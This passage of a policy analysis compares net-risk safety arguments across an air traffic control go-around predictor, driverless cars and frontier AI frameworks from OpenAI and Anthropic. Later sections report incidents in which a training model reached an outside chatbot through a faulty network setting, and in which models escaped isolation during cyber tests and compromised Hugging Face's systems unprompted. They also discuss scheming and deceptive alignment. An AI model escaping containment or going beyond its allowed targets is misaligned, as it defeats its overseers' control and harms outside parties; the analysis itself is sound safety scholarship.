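|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 m | 3,579 m | 6 actions |
| At 2 nautical miles | 44 m | 3,837 m | 6 actions |
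| At 4 nautical miles | 1,058 m | 4,514 m | 4 actions |
| At 6 nautical miles | 1,067 m | 5,482 m | 5 actions |

Without a warning, the aircraft came closer than the rules allow. A warning at two miles was too late to help, because the controller had already cleared the departure for take-off. Warnings at four and six miles changed the outcome, but the model catches fewer go-arounds at those distances. Its best recall figures, which are for two miles, are therefore largely irrelevant to separation.

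When the warning came at four miles, the controllers kept the departing aircraft on the runway and ordered the arriving one to go around. When it came at six miles, they kept the departing aircraft off the runway, and it missed its slot. They could not tell when a warning was false, so they responded the same way. A false warning at four miles therefore caused a go-around by an aircraft that would otherwise have landed, and one at six miles delayed a departure. Neither false warning brought the aircraft too close together.

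Go-arounds also carry risks other than loss of separation. Humm and Abate mention that one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially unsafe outcome, such as a problem with fuel, and the simulations did not measure this. The extra risk should be small if false warnings are as rare as they were in the tests. A harder problem is that controllers respond at four miles by ordering a go-around, which makes the forecast come true. It is then difficult to establish whether the aircraft would have landed, and so to check the tool's precision in service.

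Beller and colleagues estimate in their final report that, in 10,000 approaches, the tool would bring a demonstrable safety benefit in 7 go-arounds and reduce capacity in about 3 approaches. The 3 probably include correct warnings at six miles, which also make a departure lose its slot.

The 7 looks too high. The simulated benefit applies in poor visibility, which controllers at one airport said they have 20–25% of the time. They said that in good visibility they would separate aircraft by sight and work much as they do now. If go-arounds were equally common in all weather, fewer than 2 of the 7 would happen in the simulated conditions. Go-arounds may be more common in bad weather, but the benefit also requires heavy traffic and a departure on a conflicting route.

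The scenarios left out over-reliance by design. The engineers scripted the warnings instead of running the model, and the controllers knew beforehand whether a go-around would occur. The team did not test missed go-arounds separately because it assumed they would unfold as they do today. That assumption is reasonable for a first look at tactics, but it rules out controllers preparing less once they had the tool.

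### A wider range of conditions

The simulations also used only one set of values for aircraft weight, approach speed and other conditions. A follow-up paper, *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024), tested the new procedure across a much wider range. It used subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a chance of 1 in 10,000 can be split into four steps, each with a chance of 1 in 10. An ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce a hundred events this rare.

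The study confirmed that the new procedure could increase the distance between aircraft and avoid breaches of the separation rules when the model predicts a go-around. This makes it less likely that the earlier result depended on the chosen settings. The finding does not cover the four in five go-arounds that the model misses.

### What live use would require

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021. As Beller and colleagues describe the guidance, developers need to carry out a safety assessment and define a concept of operations, which explains how people will use the tool. SafeOPS produced early versions of both, but according to its final report, the team still had to document the quality of its data.

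The project measured the model's accuracy on past flights and the distances between simulated aircraft. It relied on expert judgement to conclude that the benefits would outweigh any confusion or complacency. Neither the measurements nor the judgement can show how controllers would behave after a year with the tool, or whether the tool would prevent more dangerous situations than it caused.

Finding this out would take a long time because the Munich data contain only about one go-around a day. At four miles, the tool would give a warning roughly every four days, and any one controller would see warnings far less often. Engineers could first test the tool's accuracy without affecting flights by running it and hiding its warnings from everyone. To learn how controllers respond when the tool gives no warning, they would have to let controllers use it and then study the go-arounds it missed.

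## Claims of net risk reduction for driverless cars and frontier AI models

### Driverless cars and the human baseline

Driverless cars are easier to assess than the SafeOPS tool because people already drive on the same roads, and their crashes are the pre-existing risk. A driverless car has a "positive risk balance" if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. The achieved risk includes every crash the driverless cars have, even kinds that a human driver would have avoided.

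Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. The strength of such a comparison depends on the baseline. A national average is a poor match for city taxis because it includes long motorway journeys. Human drivers also look safer than they are because many never report minor scrapes, while a driverless car's sensors register them.

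Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Human driving in the United States leads to roughly one death per 100 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would average three deaths in 300 million miles and would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of having none. So even a fleet with no deaths must drive about 300 million miles before its operator can be 95% confident that it causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. By then the operator will probably have changed the software many times.

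Total harm can also fall while some of it shifts from one group to another. In a hypothetical example, human drivers injure 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists, while driverless cars covering the same distance injure 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians and cyclists. Total injuries fall by 30%, but injuries to people outside the cars rise by 25%. Driverless cars may also crash in new ways, and because a fleet shares its software, one fault can affect every car on the same day.

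One reply is that human driving also spreads harm unfairly, and that banning any increase in harm to any group would rule out a system that prevents 30 of every 100 injuries. Most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others, but that doesn't help someone who never rides in a driverless car. A safety case can answer much of the objection by giving separate results for each type of crash and road user. The developers can then treat a rise in harm in any category as a reason to change the design, even if the total has fallen.

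### Arguing that a model cannot do serious harm

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, don't replace one familiar activity, so they have no obvious baseline. Their developers have borrowed the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation. But Eurocontrol did not design its method for these models, and nobody seems to have applied it to one, so the comparison here is by analogy.

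Some frontier safety cases rest on an inability argument. Analysts pick a serious harm, such as a new kind of cyberattack, work out what abilities a model would need to cause it, and test the model for them. If the model falls well short, they conclude that it cannot cause the harm. This can be a good argument, but it covers only the failure side. It gives a regulator reason to think that releasing the model will not raise the risk, but not that releasing it will lower the risk.

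Inability arguments are also becoming harder to make. In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its log of policy changes that a company threshold for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence.

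An inability argument can undercut a claim of benefit, because a model that can't find software flaws can't help either attackers or the software's defenders.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize frontier safety cases from the standpoint of safety engineering. Their main complaint is that developers argue for safety at the end, from tests on a finished model, when a safety case should follow a system from early development until it goes out of use. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because aircraft didn't crash in tests. They also fault a published template for a cyber inability argument because it supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack with evidence but no argument connecting the two.

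The demand for evidence from every stage resembles the five claims that Fowler and colleagues set out for SESAR. But Feakins and colleagues do not discuss whether a model might make anyone safer. In their example, the top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They support it by arguing that two hazards are controlled: a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

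They use "risk reduction" to mean reducing the hazards of the model itself. They mention a training method that its developers say can cut the risk of scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. This is well worth doing, but in terms of the airbag example, it reduces the harm from failure and leaves the benefit of success unknown.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, has a similar emphasis. It describes safety cases as "arguments about risk" and as an ideal the company is working towards. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave.

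OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 described it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It covers a model's research, use by staff and public release, and the model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does.

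In this account, the review examines the model and its safeguards but not the model's benefits. Even Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted cyber defenders access to stronger capabilities, appears as a safeguard, because it narrows attackers' access. An analyst using the success approach would also ask how many attacks those defenders prevent.

OpenAI's four layers stand between the model and everyone else, so they can only limit the danger that the model adds. The barriers in SESAR's risk model look similar, but they stop hazards that come from outside.

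One recent failure shows how hard it is to put a single number on such a layer. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 reports, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 35 seconds exclude the time people take to decide, which may have been most of the delay in September. Work now also stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, but this safeguard fails if monitoring misses the connection.

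### How benefits enter Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic counts benefits as well as risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 took effect in July) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. The policy's stated aim is that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

Before Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it had committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

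The company has now committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, its staff analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. They then assess the overall risk and make a "risk-benefit determination", in which they must state whether they think "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits" and, if so, why. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on development and deployment.

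Anthropic must meet extra requirements if the risk from the whole industry is high and it justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, report its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation, and set out any benefits of keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report.

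This is closer to success-and-failure assessment than OpenAI's approach is, because somebody has to write the benefits down and defend them. However, Anthropic requires a threat-by-threat analysis of risk, with test results, but sets no method, unit or standard of evidence for benefits. The benefits can include the company's "mission" and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Such work might well reduce catastrophic risk, but showing this would require estimating what research and policy would look like without Anthropic.

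Outside scrutiny of benefits is also weaker. Anthropic's questions for external reviewers do not mention benefits, though a reviewer could challenge claims about them as part of the report's general reasoning. Because Anthropic earns money from the models it releases, its judgement of their benefits particularly needs checking by someone else.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"This model reduces risk" can mean that the world is safer with the model than without it, that the model is safer than its rivals, or that total risk is below a fixed limit. In an invented example, there would be 100 serious computer intrusions per year with no frontier models and 140 with rivals' models in use. Releasing one more model raises the total to 145, an increase of 5, while a comparable rival model adds 20. The tolerable limit is 120.

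| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World with and without the model | 145 − 140 | 5 more intrusions |
| Model against a rival | 5 against 20 | A quarter of the rival's addition |
| Total risk against a fixed limit | 145 − 120 | 25 over the limit |

The developer could truthfully call its model four times safer than the rival's, even though releasing it makes everyone less safe. The 5 in the first row is the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to the existing risk from other available models and tools. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean the argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. A reader could take this to refer to either of the first two rows.

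Even the first comparison depends on a forecast of what would happen if the model were withheld. If its users would switch to the more dangerous rival, there might be 150 intrusions without the model, and releasing it would prevent 5. This possibility is the strongest argument for taking competitors into account. A fixed limit on total risk is also a poor guide once the total exceeds it. A purely defensive model that cut intrusions from 140 to 135 would still leave the total above the limit of 120, but blocking its release would mean 5 more intrusions.

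The argument against this is that each company's marginal risk can be tiny while the total risk is large. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to attackers, and access to any one of them is enough to raise intrusions from 100 to 120. Removing one model would not reduce the number of intrusions, so each company can correctly put its marginal risk at zero, even though the five models together cause 20 extra intrusions. The word "unavoidably" also implies that rivals will act the same way whatever the company does, but one company's release may push the others to release sooner.

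Benefits can be redundant in the same way. If defenders could find the same flaws with a rival's model, the marginal benefit of another model is also zero. A company that measured its risks against a world full of rival models, but its benefits against a world without AI, would overstate its model's net benefit. Anthropic's rules do not explicitly exclude using different baselines in this way, although a careful comparison with competitors should expose it.

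Baselines can also rise over time if a developer compares each new model with those already available, because its own earlier releases then count as part of the pre-existing risk. Anthropic guards against this in one threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace a scarce expert whom a team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Other comparisons would benefit from a similar fixed date.

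Anthropic has kept an absolute standard for one situation, in which it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The standard is strictest when Anthropic has the most freedom to wait. The danger from a model doesn't fall because a competitor catches up, though the standard makes sense as a response to competition. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in such a situation.

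OpenAI's published rules are closer to a fixed limit. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The phrase has no number attached. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the rules.

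### Finding software flaws for defenders

In most of its uses, a general-purpose model resembles the power station more than the airbag. It supplies something people want, such as a translation or a computer program, and the safety question is what harm it might also cause. In a few uses, it is used against a danger that already exists. Computer security is probably the clearest example, because criminals were breaking into systems long before frontier models existed.

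OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI can help defenders find and fix flaws, detect intrusions and respond to attacks on a scale that was previously impossible. OpenAI acknowledges that the same capabilities help attackers, and describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage.

A small calculation shows what has to be true for the advantage to be real. Suppose attackers would exploit 50 flaws a year in some group of programs. Defenders then use a model to find and fix 60% of the flaws before attackers reach them. If nothing else changes, attackers exploit 20. But if attackers get a similar model and find three times as many flaws, they exploit 150 × 0.4 = 60, and the programs are less safe than before. In general:

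flaws exploited = original number × increase in attackers' finds × (1 − share fixed in time)

With 60% of flaws fixed in time, defenders are better off only if the number of flaws attackers find grows less than 2.5-fold. With 80% fixed, the limit is fivefold. The formula assumes that attackers are no more likely to find the fixed flaws than the others. If both sides use similar models, they may find the same flaws first, which would favour defenders who act quickly.

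The baseline for such a claim is only partly known. Victims report some intrusions, but nobody can count undiscovered flaws. An analyst would do better to track intrusions in a defined group of programs before and after their defenders get the model, and compare the change with that in a similar group whose defenders don't get it.

Tests showing that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws do not establish a benefit, because the same ability could help attackers as well as defenders. A long list of discovered flaws is not enough either, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it. The benefit depends on how fast overworked maintainers can get fixes written and installed, which no test of the model alone can measure.

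Safeguards affect both the benefit and the harm from a model. A filter that blocks requests about software flaws slows attackers, but it also reduces the share of flaws that defenders fix in time. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer special access to vetted defenders to try to keep the benefit while limiting the harm. A success-and-failure assessment would measure how many defenders and how many attackers pass the vetting.

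An assessment of net risk has to count new hazards that arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full cyber abilities, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. An assessment limited to released products would miss this incident, which supports Feakins and colleagues' case for also covering development.

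A developer making a claim about cybersecurity can measure benefit and harm in the same unit, such as intrusions weighted by the damage they do, but this is much harder for the model as a whole. The benefit arises only where defenders use the model, while every copy carries hazards, including some unrelated to computer security, such as help with biological weapons. A developer could therefore show that intrusions really fell even though the model raised the total risk.

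Net risk is even harder to calculate when the possible harm is catastrophic. Feakins and colleagues remark that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and no finite number of prevented intrusions could then offset it. They turn to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. But this test covers the cost of extra safeguards and leaves out the dangers that the model removes. It would be more useful to compare the chance of the same catastrophe with and without the model, although any estimate would be very uncertain.

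Economic benefits don't belong in a calculation of net risk. Anthropic expects AI to speed up scientific discovery and improve healthcare and education. Better healthcare could reduce the risk of death, and an analyst could count the lives saved if there were evidence for them. Higher productivity or cheaper software may be a good reason for society to accept some risk, as it does with nuclear power, but accepting the risk does not reduce it.
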